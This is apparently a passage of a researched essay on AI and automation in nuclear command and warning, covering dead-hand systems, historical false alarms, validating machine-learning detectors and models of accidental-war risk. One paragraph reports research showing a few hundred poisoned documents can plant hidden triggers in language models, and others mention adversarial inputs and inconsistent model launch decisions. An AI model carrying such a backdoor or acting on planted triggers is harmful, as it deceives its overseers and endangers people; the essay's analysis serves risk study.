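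Rendall and colleagues reply that public assurances from several governments may not bind every nuclear power, and that weaker states losing ground might find automation appealing. This repeats the insecurity argument without a new example of a state that has automated nuclear command or launch. Still, the argument about voters does not apply to Kim Jong Un. North Korea and Israel are also the only nuclear-armed states that have not said humans will stay in control of nuclear use.

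The technical objections are good reasons to distrust machine learning, but a government that accepted them could instead automate with a rule-based trigger, which needs no training data. An enemy might still deceive the trigger's sensors.

AI could also influence a launch without having authority over it. Rivera and colleagues worried that officials might come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, effectively leaving the model in charge. AI Frontiers answers that political leaders do not blindly follow advice that contradicts their own judgement. That is probably true of most leaders, but they would be less likely to resist advice that confirmed their fears, as the Soviet VRYAN program showed. A leader might also never learn that an analyst several levels down had used AI to decide which warnings to pass on.

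### Where modern AI does matter

Hays reports that the US military is exploring AI for early warning, to help tell real missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight. Fewer false alarms would make everyone safer, and faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. But Hays warns that a faster process may also skip checking a second sensor that would have exposed an error. It is also unclear whether anyone could prove that a detector trained by machine learning would recognise a real attack.

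Decision support is a second use. Hays describes software that would simulate an enemy's reactions during a crisis and point out options that officials had missed. A dictator whose subordinates are afraid to bring bad news might value a second opinion, but those subordinates would probably choose the software's data.

Hays says the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. But work continues on AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers.

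Attackers can use AI against those networks too. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. This is a particular problem for a dead-hand system that checks whether its links to headquarters still work. Cutting the links would satisfy one of the conditions for launch, and faking a working link could prevent retaliation. Making the system less sensitive to one of these attacks could make it more vulnerable to the other.

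AI Frontiers also argues that AI shortens warning times by helping to guide hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors on their way to a target. It says these weapons could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The danger may be real, but some of the guidance methods it lists, such as adaptive control and inertial navigation, are older than modern machine learning, so the argument relies on a broad definition of AI.

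### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI may affect weaker states most by helping their enemies find and destroy their nuclear weapons, which is called AI-aided counterforce. Software can search satellite, radar and drone images for missile trucks much faster than people can. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, suggests that very advanced AI might also find submarines by mapping their wakes from satellites, or by managing huge numbers of robotic sensors at sea. Small nuclear powers are the most exposed, according to the essay, because they have fewer warheads and fewer kinds of launcher.

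After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker still has to hit it before it moves too far. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres in any direction, which leaves an area of about 1,260 square kilometres to cover. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within five kilometres, the attacker would need at least 16. If the missile arrived in five minutes, the truck could move only 3.3 kilometres, and one warhead would be enough. These numbers are illustrative and would change with roads and terrain, but they show why continuous tracking and nearby missiles are so valuable to an attacker.

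The attacker also has to destroy everything at nearly the same time.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Number of launchers | Chance of destroying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 12% |
| 99% | 20 | 82% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |

The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but a decoy that fooled the tracking software once might fool it everywhere, which would make a near-total success less likely to be a total one. The forum essay says cheap decoys and camouflage are likely to be a serious obstacle. It argues that AI probably could not destroy a large power's whole force this way, and suggests that an attacker might instead delay the launch order with a decapitation strike, hunt for the remaining launchers and try to shoot down any missiles that were launched. But it also says the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy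 a single North Korean Hwasong-18, a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile.

More established analysts also have doubts. Horowitz and colleagues doubted in 2019 that AI would make it feasible to track a whole submarine fleet. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the attacker had superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people).

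AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and that both sides used AI for tracking. The war then turned into a contest in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. The opening US strikes evidently had not destroyed everything, and against a nuclear-armed enemy, even a few missed launchers could be disastrous. But a weaker state could also conclude from the war that its launchers might be hunted constantly once fighting began.

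Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that deterrence may be undermined if an enemy merely appears able to find a state's weapons, because each side then has to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. The stronger state would struggle to correct a mistaken fear, since it can't easily prove it has no secret tracking system. Restricting the weaker state's access to AI would not reduce that fear, because the AI it fears belongs to its enemy.

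AI tracking threatens a state's weapons, so fear of it pushes the state towards automated warning and launch on warning more than towards a dead-hand system. The case for a dead hand is stronger when AI threatens the leaders instead. Israel has reportedly used AI to search for clues to Iranian leaders' movements, which suggests that AI can pose such a threat.

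## Can machine learning be validated to recognise a real nuclear attack?

Validating a warning system means showing that it will work in the conditions it is meant for. With machine learning, engineers usually test the software on real cases that were not in its training data. They can do this for missile launches, which happen often, but not for nuclear missile attacks, because no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another.

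### Three tasks and the data for each

| Task | Real cases to learn from | What nobody can test |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Hundreds a year, from missile tests, space launches and wars | Performance during a nuclear war |
| Judging that it is a nuclear attack | Many harmless launches and some conventional attacks, but no nuclear missile attack | Whether the system would recognise one |
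| Predicting an attack before launch | None | Whether any of the warning signs mean anything |

US infrared satellites compare the glow of each rocket's exhaust with that of missiles they have detected before. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*, from the last years of the Cold War, reports that the American warning centre received data on up to 600 real launches a year.

Sunlight reflecting off clouds can look like a missile's exhaust. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* how Soviet designers dealt with this. Their satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. The authors believe that filters also blocked most reflected sunlight by admitting only wavelengths that hot exhaust emits and the cold atmosphere absorbs. But the atmosphere also hid the missile until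 it had climbed at least ten kilometres, so the Soviets gave up roughly the first minute of warning to get fewer false alarms.

Detection still produces many false leads. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms went on to a higher-level threat assessment conference, and none reached the final stage, which brings in the president.

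One of those four alarms came from real missiles. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but officers still had to work out its purpose. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that working out the purpose requires an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack.

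The third task is harder still. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably signals an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. A country preparing to strike first may look just like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to respond. Its leaders may not have decided whether to attack, so there may be no decision to detect. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that machine learning could at best detect that something was unusual.

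### VRYAN, a forecast nobody could check

The Soviet Union tried the third task anyway. The KGB program VRYAN was supposed to warn when a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. According to a 1990 US intelligence review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, VRYAN used a "database of over 40,000 weighted elements", and Soviet leaders depended heavily on it during the war scare of the early 1980s. Historians disagree about how serious that scare was, and the National Security Archive (2015) notes that the CIA played down the danger in 1984.

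More data would not have helped VRYAN, because intelligence officers fed it reports that matched their leaders' fears. If every officer exaggerates in the same direction, increasing the number of inputs from 400 to 40,000 raises confidence in the estimate without correcting the bias.

The KGB also could not correct the model by checking its forecasts, because VRYAN was meant to predict an event that never happened. A quiet year could mean that the model was right, that it was wrong, or that deterrence had worked. A modern model that learned from the same reports would have the same problem, and the bias might be harder to detect because nobody would have written its weights by hand.

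### What the machines reported in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. A test scenario had got into the live computer system. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display showed the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack.

Other command centres also received data straight from the sensors, and officers there saw within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches, while NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described this to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown said officers had dismissed the alarm in under six minutes and no nuclear forces had gone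 on higher alert.

Other accounts are less reassuring. Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves in and preparing to launch. The National Security Archive reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an "attack was underway". Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but in all these accounts there was no attack and no launch.

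In 1980 a faulty chip caused three more false alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), on 28 May one command post briefly saw 2,020 missiles and another saw 9,000. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

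Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three reasons to disbelieve the 3 June alarm: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD then installed software to catch the error if it happened again, but the software failed to stop it from recurring on 6 June.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, which began in the sensors. A computer processing satellite data reported one American launch and then several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said the system had given its highest level of confidence. His crew found no fault in the equipment but could not see any missiles in the satellite's images. Investigators reportedly concluded that the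 software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system was too new to trust. He reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, ground radar had shown nothing unusual.

Podvig thinks the danger in 1983 has been somewhat exaggerated. The alarm probably reached the General Staff automatically, but other officers would likely have recognised it as false. Even if they had not, the next step would have been a preliminary command that only made it possible to send a launch order. Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch.

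A simple rule that blocked any alarm no sensor supported could have caught the American errors. It would not have worked in 1983, when the sensor itself caused the error. Petrov had to rely partly on a belief about how the United States would start a nuclear war, which no one had been able to test.

### Why simulated attacks are not enough

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that engineers would have to train a detector on simulated attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. Simulation can do part of this well, because engineers understand how missiles fly and how their exhaust glows, and can check those parts of a simulator against real tests. They can also switch off simulated sensors to see how the software performs without them.

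Developers who simulate an attack have to guess how many missiles the enemy would fire, from where and at what targets, and whether it would first jam the radars or break into the computers. They can't check these guesses against the enemy's actual plan, and the enemy has a strong incentive to attack differently.

Suppose Soviet engineers had trained a detector on hundreds of simulated American attacks, all of them massive because their planners expected that. In 1983 it might have correctly dismissed the false warning of five missiles, as Petrov did, but it might also have dismissed five real missiles aimed at command bunkers in Moscow. An enemy who knew or guessed this would have a reason to begin with a small attack. The engineers could add small attacks to the training data, but the detector would be more likely to raise an alarm over harmless launches, such as the four Soviet training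 missiles of March 1980.

The 1979 alarm illustrates another problem, because the false attack was itself a convincing simulation. A detector trained on similar scenarios and given only the same processed data would probably have classified it as a real attack. The detector's test scores would still have been excellent, because they would have measured how well its classifications matched those of the people who wrote the scenarios.

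### Changed conditions, deception and misplaced confidence

Software that performs well on familiar cases can fail when something changes. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the Northern Lights. Scientists had often launched rockets from that site, but this one was larger and configured differently. Forden and colleagues found that its upper stages resembled a Trident submarine missile on the radar, because a burned-out stage trailed behind at about the right speed and distance and the nose cone came off at about the right height. The researchers are nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at such a pattern.

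Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar operators probably never received the notice. Better pattern recognition might not have helped, because the missing information was in a letter, not the radar signal.

A nuclear crisis would change conditions much more, since the enemy might jam radars, attack satellites and move forces in ways nobody had seen before. Even a small change can matter, as in Touchent's experiment, where how likely one language model was to launch depended on whether the prompt was in English or Japanese.

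An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues describe inputs designed to make a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern machine learning, misidentify them with high confidence. They knew of no full solution in 2019. An enemy might use such inputs to hide an attack, and a third country might use them to fake one.

Attackers can tamper with the training data too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of quite different sizes, and that adding more clean data did not raise that number much. The researchers did not test missile detectors, but their result is a reason not to assume that a huge dataset would make a few malicious examples harmless.

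The third weakness is poor calibration. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Engineers can check calibration for launches by comparing thousands of predictions with what happened. There are no outcomes to compare for nuclear attacks, so a figure of 90% would at most describe how often the system is right about simulated ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common training and testing methods reward these models for guessing confidently rather than admitting uncertainty. An officer may therefore learn little by asking a language model how sure it is. Asking it the same question several times can be more revealing, because inconsistent answers, like those Jensen and colleagues found, are a warning sign.

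### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector would give mostly false alarms if real attacks were rare enough. Suppose that a real attack comes on one day in a million, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Ten million days would then bring 10 real attacks, of which the system would detect 9.9 on average, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was real would be

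9.9 / (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9%

| Change to the system | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| It detects every real attack | 9% |
| It raises a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| A second sensor must agree, and shares 1 in 1,000 of the first one's false alarms | 99% |
| A second sensor must agree, but shares 1 in 10 of the first one's false alarms | 50% |

The last two rows assume that the second sensor also detects 99% of real attacks. They show how much the American practice of checking infrared against radar depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. Two machine-learning detectors trained on the same simulated attacks could easily make the same mistakes.

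One false alarm in 100,000 days is also optimistic, because it equals about one in 270 years. The United States had at least three false alarms of a large attack in the 18 months to June 1980, or one every six months. At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, only about one alarm in 5,500 would be real.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which the detector can't measure. If the chance of attack rose to one in 1,000 per day during a crisis, an alarm from the original system would be real about 99% of the time. But a government that mistakenly believed it was in that much danger would trust the alarm just as much. Insecure states are particularly at risk of this mistake because their leaders already expect an attack.

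### Three thousand years of testing

A state that let software launch by itself would want evidence that mistaken launches were extremely rare. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how much testing that takes. If a system runs for n years without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n times a year, because a system with that failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of running that long without a failure.

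Showing that false launches happen less than once in 1,000 years would therefore take about 3,000 years of operation without one. A single false launch during the test would raise that to about 4,700 years.

The obvious ways to shorten the test don't work. Running 3,000 copies for one year would test them all under the same world events, so if that year was peaceful, engineers would learn nothing about crises. Running a simulator at 1,000 times normal speed would take three years, but the result would be only as good as the simulator. If engineers retrained the software after the test, they could not assume that the old results still applied.

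Testing for missed attacks is even less practical. By the same rule, showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of real nuclear attacks would require it to detect about 300 in a row.

In a 1993 paper, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about life-critical software, such as aircraft flight controls. They showed that it would take far too long to prove extremely low failure rates by testing. Extrapolating from how quickly testers find and fix faults does not avoid the problem. Having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on the answer, does not avoid it either, because the versions may share errors, and proving that they don't would again take too much testing.

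Aircraft makers can learn from millions of real flights, but there is no comparable record of nuclear attacks. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and this could work for a rule-based trigger with three conditions. An attack detector would first need an exact definition of what a nuclear attack looks like to the sensors, and anyone who could write one would have little need for machine learning.

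### Human judgement has not passed the test either

Nobody has validated human officers against real nuclear attacks, and their record of avoiding mistaken launches is only limited evidence that they are reliable. The United States has had warning satellites since about 1970 and has never launched on a false alarm. By the rule of three, 56 years without such a launch show only, with 95% confidence, that the average rate is below about one every 19 years.

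In all those years, the right answer has also always been "false alarm". An officer who gave that answer every time, without looking at the screen, would have a perfect record but would miss the first real attack. Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it would have led to the same conclusion if the five missiles had been real. Hart and Goldwater similarly questioned whether the American crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of stray data.

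People also sometimes fail to notice an error. Podvig recounts that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 Soviet missile command centres. All but one recognised the mistake, and that one put its unit on alert. If each centre had been able to launch on its own, that one could have launched even though the others had recognised the error.

So it would be unfair to reject machine learning just because nobody can prove it reliable. There is also a good case for using it to advise people on the first task, where data exist. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using each object's speed, shape and altitude. Similar software could compare a suspicious glow with that of known missiles or recognise a failing sensor, which might have helped in 1983. With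 600 launches a year, engineers would need about six months to gather the 300 cases required to show a miss rate below 1%, at least for the kinds of launch that occur in peacetime.

The lack of proof for human judgement does not justify letting software decide whether a launch is a nuclear attack, still less whether to respond, because the software is unproven too. People also have some advantages when they are unsure. They can telephone another command post, look for a notice about a scientific rocket or wait. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions, so no officer had to be certain from a warning alone. A state that relies on launch on warning needs much more reliable detection, whether by people or machines.

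Reducing false alarms could also make the remaining ones more dangerous. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were unreliable, and Podvig lists that general distrust among the reasons Soviet false alarms did not become dangerous. If software removed most of the errors, officers would have good reason to believe the next alarm, but less practice at questioning one. In 1980, Brown worried about the opposite problem, that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one.

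The wording on the screen can help with both. Horowitz and colleagues note that the Soviet system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to Petrov, although it had measured only a flash. If the screen had reported only a flash, Petrov would have had to work out what it meant, which would have used up some of the few minutes he had.

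## How much would automation raise the risk of accidental nuclear war?

A mistaken launch requires a false alarm and the failure of every check that should have caught it. The simplest model multiplies the two:

yearly rate of mistaken launch = serious false alarms per year × chance that one passes every check

If this rate stays constant and the alarms are independent of each other, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in T years is

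1 − exp(−rate · T)

Suppose a country has two serious false alarms a year. If its officers and leaders would launch on one in 10,000 of them, the rate of accidental launches is 0.0002 a year, and the risk of at least one over 30 years is about 0.6%. If a machine would launch on one in 1,000, the rate is 0.002 a year and the risk over 30 years is about 5.8%.

The machine therefore adds 0.18 percentage points of risk a year. In the earlier illustration, the insecure state would tolerate up to 1% a year and the secure state up to 0.01%, so only the insecure state could accept this machine.

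Automation can also change the number of alarms. If better software cut serious alarms from two a year to one every five years, this tenfold drop would cancel the machine's tenfold higher chance of launching on each alarm.

### What the published models found

*The probability of accidental nuclear war* (Marsh, 1985) modeled the American warning system in response to six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, under launch on warning, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy superpower crisis. The paper did not estimate how often such crises happen, so this figure is not a yearly risk of war.

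*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) adds that step for the United States and Russia using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In this tree, a minor alarm from one type of sensor can become a serious one and then reach the president, who may launch. An ordinary fault or a nuclear terrorist attack can set off the alarm, in calm times or in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times.

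| Yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war | If leaders might launch at any time | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

If the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war stayed at 0.02%, the risk over 30 years would be 0.6%, the same as for the human launchers in the opening example. At 7% a year, it would be almost 90%.

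History does little to narrow estimates of the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war would rule out only a yearly risk above 8%, with 95% confidence. Even that limit may be too low, because a large enough war would have left nobody to do the calculation.

### Where the inputs come from

An appendix to the 2013 article gives most of the values behind these results.

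| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minor alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms | None in four of the years, two in each of the other three | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years, depending on what counts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
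| Time to decide | Almost none to about 25 minutes | Analysts' estimates |
| Chance that leaders launch on a top-level alarm in calm times | 33% on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0% to 100%, equally likely | No cases |

The alarm counts are real data, but they are more than 40 years old and come from one country. The model assumes that the Soviet and Russian systems worked in roughly the same way. Podvig's account of Soviet launch procedure gives reason to doubt that assumption.

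The last row has the largest effect. Barrett and colleagues had no cases to learn from, so they treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. If the true figure were 1%, the mean yearly risk from crises would fall from 1% to about 0.02%. They acknowledge that they probably overestimated some inputs, but also that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail.

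Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, chose not to estimate a probability. They identified 14 routes to nuclear war, including deliberate escalation, and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to it. Estimating a probability from these incidents would require judging how close each one came to nuclear war, and historians disagree on that. Some think many of the incidents were near misses, while others think there have been none since 1945.

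Baum and colleagues also describe a 2008 model by Martin Hellman. Hellman used history to estimate that a dangerous event occurs about six times a century and becomes a major crisis a third of the time. He then guessed that a crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear use, and that nuclear use has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to all-out war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of all-out nuclear war each year, and this 25-fold range comes entirely from the two guesses.

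None of these models estimates what would happen if a machine could launch nuclear weapons. The closest estimate is Oliver Guest's personal forecast, in notes for Rethink Priorities, that narrow AI (software for specific tasks) makes nuclear war about 30% more likely over 30 years. Guest attributes roughly 30% of that increase to delegating launch decisions, so delegation would raise the risk by about 9% of its original level, for example from 10% to 10.9%. Guest assumes that no transformative AI arrives in that time and says that the forecast does not come from a formal model.

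Payne's 2026 wargame can't be used to estimate how often a real system would fail either. Its 21 games produced 46 accidents, but the game's rules set the odds of an accident. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more aggressive.

### A dead hand needs its own model

Barrett's 2016 RAND report, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, includes a separate fault tree for Perimeter. In it, an accidental launch requires that Russia has a working system, its leaders believe they are in a crisis and activate it, the system wrongly registers a nuclear attack, and the officer in the bunker lets the launch proceed. Barrett did not estimate how likely these steps are.

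Suppose that the system is on for a three-week crisis. During that time there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its sensors wrongly indicate a nuclear attack and a 1 in 100 chance that it loses all links to headquarters. If both happen, the officers fire half the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 200,000

This is a slight overestimate, because the two failures would also have to happen at about the same time.

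But they may well not be independent. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of a false attack signal by the chance of losing the links *given that signal*. If whatever caused the signal also cuts the links half the time, the result is

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 in 4,000

The risk is now 50 times higher, even though the sensors raise no more false signals than before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

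| Event | Why the sensors might indicate a nuclear attack | Why the links might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | An intruder sends false readings | The same intruder blocks the links |
| Conventional strike on command sites | Sensors pick up blasts and tremors, or the designers count a destroyed sensor as a sign of attack | Missiles destroy cables and antennas |
| Nuclear accident at home | One of the country's own warheads explodes | The explosion damages nearby equipment |
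| Nuclear terrorism, or an attack by a third country | A real nuclear explosion occurs, but the presumed enemy did not cause it | The explosion damages nearby equipment |

In the last two rows the sensors work perfectly, so better sensors would not help. The mistake is in the rule that treats a nuclear explosion and silence from headquarters as proof of an attack by a particular enemy. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, but Baum and colleagues note that several incidents may have come close.

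A conventional strike would be less likely to fool a system that also requires radiation and a flash of light. The danger is greater if the designers worry that an enemy will destroy the sensors first, because they might then make the system treat sensor failure as a sign of attack. NORAD had a similar worry, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack. A dead-hand system that did the same could count one missile strike as evidence for both of its conditions.

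Isolating the system from the internet gives only partial protection against a cyberattack. Barrett points out that in 2008 a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems through an infected flash drive. Communication links can also fail without an attack. In October 2010, American controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

The officer in the bunker may not be an independent check either. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later, during a crisis in which Russia has activated Perimeter. The officer feels the Moscow explosion and sees that the communication links are down, but does not know that Washington has been hit too. The officer has about an hour to decide whether to launch, with no other information.

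Barrett also lists meteoroids, whose frequency is easier to estimate. About one a year explodes somewhere on Earth with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT, roughly that of the Nagasaki bomb. If they fall evenly over the Earth, one would explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 16,000 years. Unlike cyberattacks and conventional strikes, meteoroids are also no more likely during a crisis, when the system is on.

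Keeping the system off in calm times is therefore a major safeguard. With a 2% yearly chance of a crisis and a 1 in 4,000 chance of a mistaken launch in each crisis, the risk over 30 years is about 0.015%. If leaders left the system on permanently and every three-week period were as dangerous as a crisis, the 30-year risk would be about 12%. The true figure would be lower, since attacks on command networks are rarer in calm times.

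### Why crises dominate the risk

In Barrett and colleagues' model, the United States and Russia are in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time on average, but crises account for about half of the estimated risk. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

One reason is that officers may run out of time to rule out a minor alarm. The model gives the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the time to decide runs out as

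exp(−w/y)

where w is the time available and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If y is 3.5 minutes and an apparent attack by land-based missiles leaves 16 minutes, about 1% of alarms remain unresolved. If the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine, w is close to zero and almost all of them do.

At the average American rate for 1977–1983, a three-week crisis would produce about eight minor alarms. The chance that at least one stayed unresolved would be about 8% if they all looked like land-based missiles, and close to 100% if they all looked like nearby submarine missiles. Wallace and colleagues' estimate of 50% lies between these figures.

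Militaries also lower their standards of evidence in a crisis. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, says NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and needed positive signs from only two of them for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to trigger the warning. An officer might notice that the second source was only general tension, which software following the same rule would miss.

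Multiplying yearly averages hides the fact that the number of serious alarms and the chance that each leads to a launch can rise together in a crisis. If a crisis made serious alarms five times as frequent and each one five times as likely to lead to a launch, the rate of mistaken launches would be 25 times its normal level. A dead-hand system that leaders switch on only in a crisis would operate only under those conditions.

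### Two automated systems facing each other

If two rivals each had a system with the same independent risk of a mistaken launch, the total risk would be about twice that of one system. It could be much higher if the systems reacted to each other. An essay from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how this kind of reaction could happen even without automation. One side puts its forces on higher alert while it checks a false alarm. The other side notices and does the same, which seems to confirm the original alarm.

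Suppose each step towards war has a fixed chance of provoking another. If people respond to half of these steps, the chance that the exchange continues for ten more steps is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If automated systems respond to 90% of them, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The automated systems are less than twice as likely to respond to each step, but the exchange is about 350 times as likely to continue for ten more. It might also happen too quickly for anyone to contact the other side.

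*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that failures could cascade when several AI models work together, and that it would be hard to de-escalate after an enemy mistook an accident for aggression. Guest is more sceptical that a clash between autonomous conventional weapons could spread quickly to nuclear forces, because such weapons are most useful where communications are poor, and the resulting delays would give people time to intervene.

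The risk of accidental nuclear war depends on what the automated systems respond to. Automated warning and launch on warning react to an enemy's movements, so two opposing systems could set each other off. Dead-hand systems that respond only to a nuclear explosion at home would not react to an enemy's alert, but one leader could still switch on a system after learning that the other had done so. If one side launched a nuclear strike by mistake, the other's dead hand might also turn that error into a full-scale war.

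### Could a dead hand lower the risk?

Barrett takes seriously the Soviet officers' argument that Perimeter let leaders wait, and a footnote in Guest's notes calls the system a safety measure. It is one only if it prevents more mistaken launches than it causes.

Suppose leaders face one serious false alarm in a crisis, and a dead hand halves the chance that they launch in response. If the dead hand requires both lost links and an explosion, it adds a 1 in 4,000 chance of a mistaken launch, as in the common-cause example. If it requires only lost links, it adds a 1 in 200 chance, because there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing the links and officers then fire half the time.

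| Chance that leaders launch on the alarm without a dead hand | Total risk with a dead hand that needs an explosion and lost links | Total risk with a dead hand that needs only lost links |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.03% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.53% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.51% |

Either system cuts the risk almost in half if leaders would otherwise be quick to fire, but raises it if they would almost certainly have waited. Soviet witnesses disagreed about which was true of their own leaders, so we can't say whether Perimeter made the world safer, even if it worked exactly as intended.

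The last column is more relevant to a state that fears a conventional decapitation strike, because a system that waits for a nuclear explosion would not respond to a conventional attack. Such a state would benefit less from a dead hand, and its leaders would have to be more inclined to launch on warning for the system to reduce the risk at all.

The assumption that a dead hand halves the chance of launching is also doubtful. A dead hand does not protect the missiles, so a government with a few exposed launchers might feel just as much pressure to use them early. Leaders who do feel safer might take more risks and get into more crises. If the risk per crisis fell from 10% to 5% but the number of crises doubled, the total risk would be about the same.

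### What the numbers are good for

Officials already rely on some estimate of the risk when they choose between nuclear policies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that forecasting influences policy whether or not decision-makers call it that. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that arms control negotiators rarely use formal risk assessment, and that the intuitive methods they use instead can give very different results. With an explicit model, two people can at least see which assumption they disagree about.

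Models are more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting, because some of the unknowns cancel out in a comparison. For example, Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect of keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which gives its leaders more time to decide. The median yearly risk fell from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country did this and to 0.3% if both did. If leaders were a tenth as likely to launch as the model assumes, all three figures would be roughly ten times too high, but moving both countries' submarines would still cut the risk by about two-thirds.

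The model can also help identify which inputs most need study. Those with the largest effect on the results included the time available to decide, the number of serious alarms and the chance that leaders launch in response to a top-level alarm. The probability of nuclear terrorism was also very uncertain but had much less effect.

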